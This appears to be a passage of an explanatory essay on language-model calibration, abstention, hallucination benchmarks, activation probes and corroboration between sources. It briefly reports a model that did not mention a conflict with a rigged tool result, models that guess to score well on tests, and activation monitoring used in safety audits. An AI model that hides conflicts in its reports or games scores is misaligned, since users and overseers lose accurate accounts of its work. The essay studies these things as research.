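The calibration error is the average gap, (5 + 10 + 20 + 25) / 4, or 15 percentage points. If the bins held different numbers of answers, larger bins would count more. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins of equal size.

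This model is overconfident, but its percentages are still informative, because answers in the top bin are right more often than those in the bottom one. A user with the table could read "95 percent" as 70 percent.

A model's confidence can also be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its calibration error is zero, but right and wrong answers get the same confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias call the ability to separate them discrimination, which AUROC measures. A constant confidence of 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

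### Word probabilities, true-or-false judgments and stated percentages

Researchers use "confidence" for several different numbers. One is the probability that the model assigns to the exact words of its answer. This can understate the model's confidence in a claim, because the same claim can be worded in several ways. If a model assigns 45 percent to "Bergen" and 30 percent to "the city of Bergen", its combined probability for the place is 75 percent, which is higher than either figure alone.

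Another measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). Someone using a chat app sees only the verdict, but can ask several times in new conversations and count how often the model says "true".

The third number is the percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is. It need not match the other two. For example, when asked where Marta Ellingsrud, an invented botanist, was born, a model might give "Bergen" a probability of 60 percent. When asked whether that answer is true or false, it might give "true" a probability of 75 percent. It might then write that it is 95 percent sure, and the user would see only this last figure.

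### What early tests of self-knowledge found

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether three early models' probabilities matched their accuracy on questions, and concluded that they did not. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic got better results from larger models. They tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly base models. Much of the later research built on their work.

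On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can apparently compare candidate answers without being good at noticing when all of them are wrong. When it is asked about an obscure fact, all the answers it comes up with may well be wrong.

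The researchers then had the models answer open questions and judge their own answers. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. It became reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples, and answers that scored above 50 percent were right far more often than answers in general.

The model also judged an answer better when it first saw five of its own attempts at the question. In one example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the attempts are James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson. The model then judges whether Monroe is right. A user can do the same by collecting answers in separate conversations and pasting the list into a new one.

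Models were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, to which they had already given a fairly high probability.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of right answers as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on programming and only 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage, and calibration was often poor. A model that can predict its own mistakes on one kind of question may therefore fail to do so on another.

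A model's prediction of whether it will answer correctly may also partly reflect how hard the question is in general, rather than what that particular model knows. For example, it could learn that questions about little-known people are hard for everyone. But in a comparison of two similarly capable models with different training data, each predicted its own results somewhat better than it predicted the other's, so general difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the predictions.

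The researchers also tried having models write their predictions as percentages, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gains.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Kalai and colleagues reprint two histograms that OpenAI published in 2023, comparing GPT-4's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities closely matched the accuracy after pretraining, with a calibration error of 0.7 percentage points, but the error was 7.4 points after reinforcement learning.

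Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in Anthropic's models. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the responses that earn the most reward, so its probabilities become more extreme. The researchers largely corrected this by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities. If a model gives one of two options 95 percent and the other 5, this changes the split to about 76 and 24. The same temperature worked on three sets of questions.

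That correction doesn't help most users, because it applies to probabilities that chat apps don't show. It also leaves the model's preferred option unchanged, so it can't fix a wrong answer. The GPT-4 histograms cover only the choice between A, B, C and D, so they don't show whether GPT-4's written percentages were reliable.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

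Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets four right, so it scores 64 and ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer with invented details.

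"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding more hallucination tests would not solve the problem as long as the main tests still reward guessing. It proposes giving each question a confidence target, t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

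If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the target t. At a target of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. With an 80 percent chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, so the model should answer.

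Some school exams and earlier hallucination tests have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty, so that one model can do well at every target by changing how often it answers. An evaluator can then check whether errors become rarer as the target rises, without asking the model for a percentage.

A user can also set a confidence target in the prompt, but the model may not follow it, as DeepSeek's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday suggest.

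### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that penalises guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues would call this a confidence target of 0.5. At launch, the test had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

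Scores have risen a great deal since then. The current version has 3,000 questions, and models answer them closed-book. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in early November 2026, answering 68 percent of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, compared with 46 for Claude. (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released newer models later that month.)

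The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Suppose a model has 68 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 70 percent, which are close to Claude's figures. It answered about 22 percent of all the questions wrongly, which is 70 percent of the 32 percent it didn't answer correctly. Of the answers it gave, 68 out of 90, or about 75 percent, were right.

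Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was only 11 percent. The table uses the published scores to estimate how each model would do on 1,000 questions. It also includes an earlier comparison, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that used the first version of the test.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Share of full answers that were right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
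| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 590 | 45 | 365 | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 630 | 190 | 180 | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 500 | 75 | 425 | 87% |

If we know only that the model gave an answer, one from Gemini 4 Carbon deserves more trust than one from Claude Fable 5.1, but Gemini gives no answer more often. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so rows from different versions aren't directly comparable.

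The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If Claude had correctly answered 50 of the 100 questions it left unanswered, it would still have 220 wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 69 to 81 percent because the denominator would have 50 fewer questions. A weak model can also have a very low rate if it rarely answers. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. It therefore makes sense to look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

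Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. We can see this by scoring the two version 1.1 results at different confidence targets:

| Target | Cost of an error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 680 | 590 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 460 | 545 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 455 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1,300 | 185 |

A user may prefer Claude if they can easily check the answers, but otherwise has good reason to prefer Gemini. Either model might abstain more if the prompt specified a higher penalty, so the last two rows are only a rough guide.

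Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the company's overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucinations for another 5 percent. AA-Omniscience results may still overstate how well models handle very obscure facts, since the questions cover professional subjects on which people have published a lot.

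### What it costs to abstain

Yona and colleagues argue that models can't perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so a model that abstains to avoid wrong answers must also withhold some right ones. In their review of earlier work, confidence measures usually had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

In one simulation, a well-calibrated model got 25 percent of questions wrong when it answered all of them. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing wrong answers to 5 percent of questions meant withholding 52 percent of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers withheld was about 28 percent, and it fell below 5 percent only when the AUROC was at least 0.95.

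Gemini 4 Carbon seems to do better than this suggests. It gave 45 wrong answers to Claude's 220, which is also a cut of about 80 percent. By the simulation's figures, a model that started with Claude's 680 right answers and made that cut would keep about 330 of them with an AUROC of 0.71, or 490 with 0.85. Gemini gave 590 right answers. It may detect its own likely errors better than the methods Yona and colleagues reviewed, or it may be able to answer more of the questions correctly than Claude. We can't tell which without knowing how many Gemini would get right if it had to answer all of them.

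Even so, Gemini 4 Argon scored 5 percentage points lower on accuracy than Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. One likely reason is that the newer model abstains on questions where a guess would sometimes have been right.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. A common method uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). With a stated confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right.

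Suppose the model has a 60 percent chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 0.9, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. At a stated confidence of 1, the expected penalty is 0.40, and at 0.6 it is 0.24. That is the lowest possible expected penalty, so the model does best when its stated confidence matches its real chance of being right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues used this idea in *Beyond binary rewards*, a 2025 paper published at ICLR 2026. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. A model that reports its true chance of being right, p, has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². It therefore can't gain by choosing an answer with no chance of being right and reporting zero confidence. They found that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration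 worse.

In a position paper for ICML 2026, Yona and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call faithful uncertainty: a model's words should match its internal uncertainty. They think a model should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" when it might well give a conflicting one. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to this goal.

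This approach is attractive because a model only has to detect how strongly it favours Bergen over other places as Ellingsrud's birthplace, not whether Bergen is correct. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for false claims that a model makes confidently. They would treat a false claim with a suitable warning as a hypothesis, and the user would still get the correct answers that a stricter model would have withheld.

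Changing the definition doesn't make any claim more likely to be true, though. A model that answers "Bergen" ten times out of ten would be faithful if it said it was sure, even though Ellingsrud came from Bodø. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them. For obscure facts, a faithful statement of confidence therefore fails to flag the same errors that repeated questioning misses.

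Training a model to express uncertainty faithfully is also difficult, because the right example answers depend on what that model has learned. Training it to answer "I don't know" when it does know teaches it to express false doubt, while training it on confident statements of facts it hasn't learned teaches it to sound sure when it is guessing. The model's knowledge also changes during training, so the examples can go out of date.

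A model may also learn when to sound doubtful without learning to detect its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions a rare name. Because it has learned few facts about obscure people, its hedging would look appropriate on a test about them, but it would hedge just as much on the facts it had learned. They also point to an attempt to train models to report their mistakes, which worked for deliberate breaches of safety rules but didn't carry over to hallucinations.

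Special prompts, further training and direct adjustments to a model's internal activity have all shown promise for making stated confidence more reliable. Models trained to think before answering are also better at expressing their confidence. But some studies found that thinking also made models hallucinate more, so a model can get better at reporting its uncertainty without making fewer errors.

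### Why good average calibration can hide bad calibration on obscure facts

Calibration error is an average over the questions in a test, and most tests contain many facts that models know well. Suppose a model says it is 90 percent sure of each of 1,000 answers. It gets 855 of 900 right on well-known subjects, but only 45 of 100 on obscure ones. Its calibration error is zero because 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, even though it is overconfident about obscure subjects.

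| Subjects | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Share right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Well known | 900 | 90% | 855 | 95% |
| Obscure | 100 | 90% | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall. It is slightly too cautious about well-known subjects and far too confident about obscure ones, but the two errors cancel out. Someone who asks only about obscure people would find that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 45 percent of the time.

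A model's confidence has to drop sharply on rare facts to stay calibrated. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, only 5 percent of LLaMA-3-8B's answers about the least viewed subjects were right, so its average confidence in those answers would have needed to be 5 percent.

A published calibration error is useful only if the test resembles the user's questions. Even a test of only obscure facts can mislead if it mixes different kinds of facts. A model may be too cautious about places of work and too confident about dates of birth, and these errors can cancel out in the overall score.

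### What "I'm not sure" tells a user

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" is evidence against a claim if the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a model hedges on 20 percent of its true claims and 50 percent of its false ones. The likelihood ratio in favor of the claim being true is then 0.4 for a hedged answer and 1.6 for a plain one.

| Base rate | After a hedge | After a plain answer |
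|---:|---:|---:|
| 52% | 30% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 8% |

With these invented figures, a claim about a little-known person is still very likely to be false when the model states it without hedging. If the model hedged on every answer, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the user would learn nothing from the hedge. A lack of hedging is weak evidence that a claim is true, because Yona and colleagues report that current models usually sound confident even when they would give conflicting answers to the same question.

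A user can test whether a model's warning reflects real uncertainty by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the answers vary, the uncertainty was probably real. If the model gives the same answer with the same warning every time, it may only be hedging on that subject by default, and the warning should count for less.

Models can also hedge for reasons unrelated to whether they learned the fact. The question may be ambiguous, or post-training may have made the model cautious about a subject such as medicine. Asking "What exactly are you unsure about?" can help with an ambiguous question, though the model's explanation isn't proof of why it hedged.

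A general warning at the end of a long answer doesn't show which claims are doubtful, so the user still has to ask about each one.

A model that says "I don't know" may still have learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that turning thinking on sometimes recovers it. But Yona and colleagues cite research in which thinking also made models less likely to abstain, so an answer that appears only with thinking on may be a guess.

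## Do a model's internal activations show whether it is remembering?

A model's description of its own confidence is only more generated text, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can examine the calculations behind its answer. If recalling a fact and inventing one involve different calculations, a detector could tell them apart even when the answers read alike.

### What activations are

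A model turns each token of a question into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers that change them. These numbers, called activations, depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same for every question. Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, with 8,192 activations per token in each, so a ten-token question produces about 6.5 million.

Cheang and colleagues start from a three-step account of recall. When a model processes "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers add information about Obama to the activations at his name. In the middle layers, attention (the mechanism that lets one token's activations draw on another's) carries some of that information to the last word. The upper layers then extract the birthplace, making "Honolulu" the most probable next token.

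If the model has learned nothing about a person, the name adds little information to the activations at the last word. Those activations then depend mostly on the rest of the sentence, and the model predicts a city that would be plausible for almost anyone.

### How to train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to sort activations. Training one takes five steps:

1. Ask the model a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers.
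2. Save its activations at a fixed point, such as the last word of each question.
3. Label each set of activations by whether the model's answer was right or wrong.
4. Fit a formula that separates the two groups.
5. Test the formula on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The formula is often a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights, b is a constant, σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. A real probe uses thousands of activations, but suppose there were only two, 0.8 and −0.3, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum would be 1.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is 0.80, so the probe would estimate an 80 percent chance that the answer is wrong.

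The probe is trained on labels that show which answers were right, but not why, so it will use any pattern that accompanies right answers in the training questions. If most of the right answers concern famous people, a probe can score well by detecting fame. We therefore need other experiments to find out what a successful probe has detected.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

A probe might detect whether the model recognises the subject's name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few components from a large learned list. They found components that indicate whether a model recognises something as a subject it can recall facts about. For example, some respond when the model doesn't know an athlete or a film.

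Ferrando and colleagues found that these components also influence whether a chatbot refuses to answer, and that they disrupt the attention that normally carries facts about a subject to the last word. The researchers had trained their autoencoders on the base model, before any chat training, which suggests that the base model could already recognise names and that chat training put this ability to a new use.

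In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude. The model declines to answer by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress the refusal. If a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, these features can still suppress the refusal, and the model then answers from a guess or a misleading association.

The two obituaries of Marta Ellingsrud, the invented botanist, don't mention her birthplace. If a user asks where she was born, her name may be just familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the chatbot might answer "Bergen". Her assistant, Olav Tveitmoen, appears in no training text, so the refusal should hold and the chatbot should answer "I don't know". A chatbot that works like this may be more misleading about people it has learned a little about than about people it has learned nothing about.

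### Associated errors resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues tested how well activations can separate right answers from wrong ones. They asked for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Guesses at such details are rarely right, so few of the correct answers are likely to be lucky guesses.

They sorted the errors by blocking the model's attention to the person's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. If a model gives Bergen a 60 percent probability as Ellingsrud's birthplace, but only 4 percent when it can't use her name, that answer depends heavily on the name. If it gives Oslo 20 percent for Tveitmoen with or without his name, the name doesn't affect that probability.

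The researchers measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and rises the more they differ. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Mistral-7B, a second small model, made the two kinds of error in proportions similar to LLaMA-3-8B's.

Inside LLaMA, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The activations at the name were about equally strong for both, but around 5 percent weaker in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The difference was clearer at the last word, where Cheang and colleagues compared activations across questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. By layer 25, the average similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers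 and among associated errors, because the model had added different information for each person. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated errors, because the model had little to add.

Some of this follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name, so they were bound to find strong attention there. But they also ran a partly independent check by corrupting the activations at the name and at the last word. Both changes had a large effect on correct answers and associated errors, and a smaller effect on unassociated errors.

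They then trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. These are the average AUROCs for LLaMA over five random splits:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last word to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
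| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The top three rows show probes, and the other two show methods that need no activations. The probe at the name reaches 0.91 on unassociated errors using activations from before the model starts its answer, so it seems to detect something close to recognition.

An AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors is better than chance but not very useful. At one threshold, detection caught 87 percent of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 32 percent of correct answers. A correct answer is therefore about 7 times as likely to pass as an unassociated error, but only 1.7 times as likely to pass as an associated one.

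These results suggest that probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. If LLaMA draws on real information about Ellingsrud to give the wrong birthplace, a probe will often classify the answer as recall. Adding examples of associated errors to the training set doesn't solve this. When Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on both kinds of error, the AUROC for detecting unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

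### Why popularity matters

How much this weakness matters depends on the subject. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, 94 percent of LLaMA's answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views were unassociated errors and only 1 percent were associated ones. Unassociated errors, which probes detect well, therefore made up about 99 percent of all errors about these people, compared with 71 percent for the most viewed people. This makes probes better suited to questions about obscure people than to obscure facts about famous people, where the model has many misleading associations with a familiar name.

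However, page views alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated errors, so part of a probe's success may come from telling famous people from obscure ones. That ability wouldn't help someone whose questions are all about obscure people. The published scores don't show how well the probes work within the least viewed group, so a developer who wants to use one on obscure people, such as parish clerks, should test it on that group.

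### What remains after a model learns to decline

Developers can also use the difference in activations to train a model to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while still answering 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It then declined 82 percent of the new questions that had led to unassociated errors and 28 percent of those that had led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

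Training on associated errors instead helped little. The model then declined to answer only 33 percent of the questions that had led to new associated errors, probably because these errors have no common pattern to learn.

We can estimate how the first kind of training would affect 1,000 answers about the most viewed people, assuming that the same rates apply to them:

| Answers | Before training | After training |
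|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 520 | 367 |
| Associated errors | 140 | 101 |
| Unassociated errors | 340 | 61 |

The share of correct answers rises from 52 to 69 percent, but associated errors now make up 62 percent of errors, up from 29 percent. A probe would then help less, because the model already declines many of the questions the probe would have flagged. The scores in the earlier table come from a base model that answered every question, so they may be too high for a modern chatbot that often abstains.

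### How leaked answers inflated detection scores

Many papers report high scores for detectors that use activations, but some of those scores come from flaws in the tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, running all of them on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other open models.

In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one. To measure how well wording alone could distinguish them, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a detector that compares the text of the two answers without using the model. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval (general questions), 0.89 on a set of questions about legal cases, 0.71 on MedHallu (medicine) and 0.69 on TruthfulQA (factual questions). Activations reflect the text in the prompt, so a probe can score well by detecting the same differences in wording.

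The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, compares a model's activations at four points between 60 and 85 percent of the way through its layers. On HaluEval, it scored 0.96 when the answers were in the prompt, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

In the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, models wrote their answers freely, and the answers were labelled afterwards. On HaluBench, DRIFT reached 0.91 and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023 that reads the last token at a single layer, matched both scores. Both are supervised probes, which learn from answers labelled right or wrong. Most methods that work without such labels did only a little better than chance. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, scored 0.54.

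Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that these two are the only consistently reliable probes, but their results are less clear-cut. At least two other methods scored above 0.8 on HaluBench. The paper also reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method on RAGTruth, but its results table lists one at 0.78. The wording detector scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so surface clues may explain some of the two probes' success even without leaked answers.

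DRIFT and SAPLMA both fell to about chance on RAGTruth, but this is weak evidence about recall, because RAGTruth tests whether an answer is faithful to documents supplied in the prompt. A model can fail by stating a correctly remembered fact that isn't in the documents, or pass by repeating a mistake from them.

None of the six datasets measures closed-book recall of obscure facts. The legal cases may come closest, and on those SAPLMA scored 0.48 and DRIFT 0.53. These scores are discouraging, but they are hard to interpret because the prompts contained the answers.

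Probes also transferred badly between datasets. A version of DRIFT trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.59 on HaluBench. One trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31, so it tended to rate true answers as more suspect than false ones. Kadavath and colleagues had a similar problem with models trained to predict their own mistakes. A probe trained on general trivia may therefore be useless for land records.

The leak doesn't explain Cheang and colleagues' finding that probes can detect unassociated errors, because their prompts contained no answers. But the finding comes from tests of two small models on four kinds of question about people.

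### Flagging invented names during generation

The probes described so far each give one score to a whole answer. A long answer may mix real facts with invented ones, so it would be more useful to know which parts are suspect. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) look for invented names while the model is still writing. A program that does this can mark a doubtful person, place or title as soon as it appears, or stop the model before it makes further claims based on that name.

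In a biography of Ellingsrud, a probe of this kind might pass "Bergen" as her workplace but flag an invented article title. Made-up names should be fairly easy to flag, because the model has learned nothing about them. A real name in the wrong place is probably harder. If the biography says her supervisor was Axel Blytt, a real Norwegian botanist who died before she was born, the model may well recognise his name, and the probe may then miss the error.

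### Translating activations into text

A probe gives only a score for the property it learned to detect, but researchers have also built tools that describe an activation in ordinary language. Anthropic has made monitoring activations a priority, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

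*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other attempts to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

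In one case, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this explanation.

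Someone checking an obscure claim would similarly want to know whether it came from the prompt, came from training or was invented. But the paper's evaluations don't test whether descriptions can separate recalled facts from invented ones.

The descriptions also contain confabulations. One described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. This is much like an associated error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more accurate about a passage's theme than about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Descriptions became more informative during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

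Readers can catch a false claim about a passage by checking the passage, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model knew. The researchers deleted single claims from descriptions to see whether the reconstruction got worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

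Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to answer direct questions about an activation, such as "Does the model know this person?", and found that simple changes in wording could shift the models' scores by 10 percent in either direction. Some answers were confident inventions, which were harder to spot because they were built from material in the question. An unprompted statement is better evidence than a reply to a leading question, as is also true when questioning a chatbot directly.

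Anthropic used these descriptions in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company's researchers read them for themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. If a description indicates that the model doesn't recognise a name in an obscure claim, that is a good reason to investigate the claim further, but not enough to reject it.

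### Who can use these methods

Developers can read their own models' activations, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. The equipment for a large model is expensive, but a university department can afford it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compressed Llama-3.3-70B enough to read its activations on a single graphics processor with 46 GB of memory. Once the model was loaded, reading the activations took about 10 milliseconds per prompt, and SAPLMA took another 111 milliseconds. SelfCheckGPT needed ten more runs of the model for each prompt.

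Collecting the labelled answers is harder. Training a probe for nineteenth-century land sales takes several hundred answers on that subject that someone has already checked, and the user wanted to avoid checking. The effort makes sense for an archive with 50,000 claims to sort, but not for a person with a single claim to check.

Translating activations takes more computation because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each one. Anthropic says this makes it impractical to run on every token of a long conversation. The company has released the tool's code, translators already trained for several open models, and a public demonstration on the website Neuronpedia.

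People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through an app can't see activations. They could paste a chatbot's claim into an open model and run a probe there, but the result would reflect what the open model had learned, not what the chatbot had.

Chatbot users without a probe may not be missing much, since they can repeat a question and look up page views for free. In tests by Cheang and colleagues, comparing five answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.84 on LLaMA's unassociated errors, while page views reached 0.87 and the best probe 0.93. On associated errors, the scores were 0.62, 0.48 and 0.69. All three methods partly measure whether the model has learned about the subject, so a probe's result isn't independent support for an answer that has already passed the other two checks.

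## When does agreement between models or sources count as corroboration?

A user who can't settle a claim by questioning one chatbot may ask another or search the web. A matching answer corroborates the first only if the two sources are independent. Both may have taken the answer from the same place, in which case the match adds no support.

### A hundred copies are one observation

Historians count observations rather than documents. According to *Introduction to the Study of History*, an observation that a hundred authors reproduce is still one observation. Agreement is valuable because people tend to make different mistakes. If several people observed an event separately and describe it the same way, it most likely happened that way.

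Langlois and Seignobos suggest ways to test whether accounts are independent. Two observers never notice exactly the same things, so accounts that give the same details in the same order must come from one observation. A few points of agreement between accounts that otherwise differ are therefore stronger evidence than a perfect match. If only one person could have seen the event, every account of it comes from that person. Even separate observers can give the same false account if they share an interest or a prejudice. When historians can't tell whether accounts are independent, they shouldn't treat the agreement as conclusive.

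The Gospels of Matthew, Mark and Luke tell many of the same stories, often in the same order and in similar words. All three include the story of the rich young man, but most scholars think Matthew and Luke drew on Mark, so the three versions count as one source. The Lord's Prayer is in Matthew and Luke but not in Mark. Many scholars think both writers took it from a lost source, while others think Luke used Matthew. Either way, the two versions aren't independent. The crucifixion has broader support, since Paul's letters and the histories of Josephus and Tacitus also mention it.

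### How shared errors reveal a shared source

Two accounts may agree because both are right, so a shared mistake is better evidence of a common source. Scholars use shared mistakes to work out how manuscripts are related. *Error, conjunctive*, a reference entry on the method, gives an example from a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. One manuscript has "omnia" ("all things"), which the context requires, but two others have "divina" ("divine things"). Two scribes are unlikely to have made that mistake separately. If other differences show that neither of the two manuscripts with "divina" is a copy of the other, both must descend from a lost copy that contained the error.

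Many shared errors are less informative. *Error, indicative or significant* explains that a useful error is one that copyists would be unlikely to make independently and couldn't easily correct. For example, Mark calls Herod Antipas a king, though he was actually a tetrarch, a lesser title. Matthew first calls him a tetrarch but later in the same story calls him a king, perhaps following Mark. This is weaker evidence than "divina", because people may have loosely called Herod a king anyway.

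The same reasoning applies to language models, whose developers train them on much of the same public text. If two models give the same false title for an obscure dissertation, they probably share a source, which we couldn't infer from both naming Paris as the capital of France. But two models might also make the same error by association, without having read it anywhere. For example, both might give Bergen as the birthplace of Marta Ellingsrud, the invented botanist from Bodø.

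### How often models make the same mistake

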